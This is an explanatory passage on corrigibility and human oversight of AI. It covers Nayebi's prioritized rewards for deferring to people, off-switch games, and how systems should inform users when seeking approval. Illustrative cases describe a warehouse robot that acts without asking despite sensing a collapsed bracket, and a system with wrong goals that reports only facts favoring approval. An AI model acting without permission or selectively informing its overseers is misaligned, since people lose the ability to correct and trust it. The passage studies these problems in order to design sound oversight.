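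Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes making obedience a goal in its own right, so that it does not depend on the system's uncertainty. The system has five separate rewards, in order of priority:

1. waiting for the person's decision
2. keeping the off switch working
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding irreversible changes
5. doing the task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without approval. Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is always to wait, whatever each side knows and even if the person makes mistakes. The proof assumes the rewards are known, but a developer would have to train a model to estimate them. The guarantee weakens as the errors in those estimates grow.

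Nayebi also proves that accepting a veto does not guarantee a good result, since a system can wait for approval, receive it and then do harm. To rule out harm on average, Nayebi must assume that switching the system off is harmless and that people refuse whenever the action looks worse to them than stopping. People who click through permission prompts violate the second assumption. The first can also fail, for instance if a car stops abruptly on a motorway, so developers need to design a safe way to stop. They also need to decide in advance who may use the switch. The toddler example supports giving it to a capable adult, but not letting the car judge which adults to obey.

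A system can obey a refusal without concluding that the action was bad. If the file-deletion assistant asks about all code, training it on the user's refusals would teach it nothing about which type to run, but it should still stop when the user says no.

### Informing the person before asking

Obedience lowers the average result much less if the person knows what the system knows. In the file-deletion game, the assistant only has to add one sentence to its request, such as "This code is for version 2.0." Users then approve code that works on their computer and refuse code that does not. The average result is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, which is better than the 7/4 from sometimes acting without permission. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the system can pass on everything it has observed, always waiting for permission is an optimal policy.

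The assistant could instead ask which version the user has and then decide by itself. This also gives an average of 2, so the two methods are equally good in the model. But if nobody can verify the assistant's goals, it is safer to inform the user and let them decide.

Requiring the system to pause also avoids the odd effect of information on waiting, which arises only if the system chooses when to ask. If it must always ask, a rational user cannot do worse on average by learning more. In the game with three versions, the average payoff is 1 when users see only the first digit, 7/6 when they see the full number, and 5/3 when they also know the type of code. Real users can be overwhelmed or misled by extra information, so a prompt should give only the few facts that could change their answer. The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues suggests that facts are also safer than a recommendation.

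A robot's request for approval can itself warn the human of a problem. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that plans to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, but the human operator cannot see this. The grab is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a problem, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would approve. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that predicts her approval gains nothing by asking. It grabs the item without asking, although its sensor data imply that the load will probably fall.

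If the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, the request alone is enough reason for her to stop it. Without that understanding, she would stop it only if she already thought the risk was above 34%. An agent that asks about every action has to state the danger explicitly in its prompts, because being asked doesn't warn anyone of a hazard.

The warehouse operator could also learn from accidents over repeated rounds, though some loads would fall along the way. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, had already extended the off-switch game to repeated rounds and to questions that carry a penalty. They trained one language model as the agent and another as its overseer, and the two learned to ask and intervene mainly at risky steps. Since the overseer was a model, the experiment does not show whether people would stay as attentive.

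A system can be honest and still inform people poorly. Nayebi's third reward requires every message to be true, but a system that says nothing also satisfies it. Only the task reward, which has the lowest priority, gives the system a reason to say something useful. A system with the wrong goals might also report only the true facts that make approval more likely, much as the installer left error messages out of its log. Where possible, the facts in a prompt should therefore come from a source that the system cannot edit. For example, before an agent deletes a folder, the program that displays the prompt could check directly whether a backup exists.
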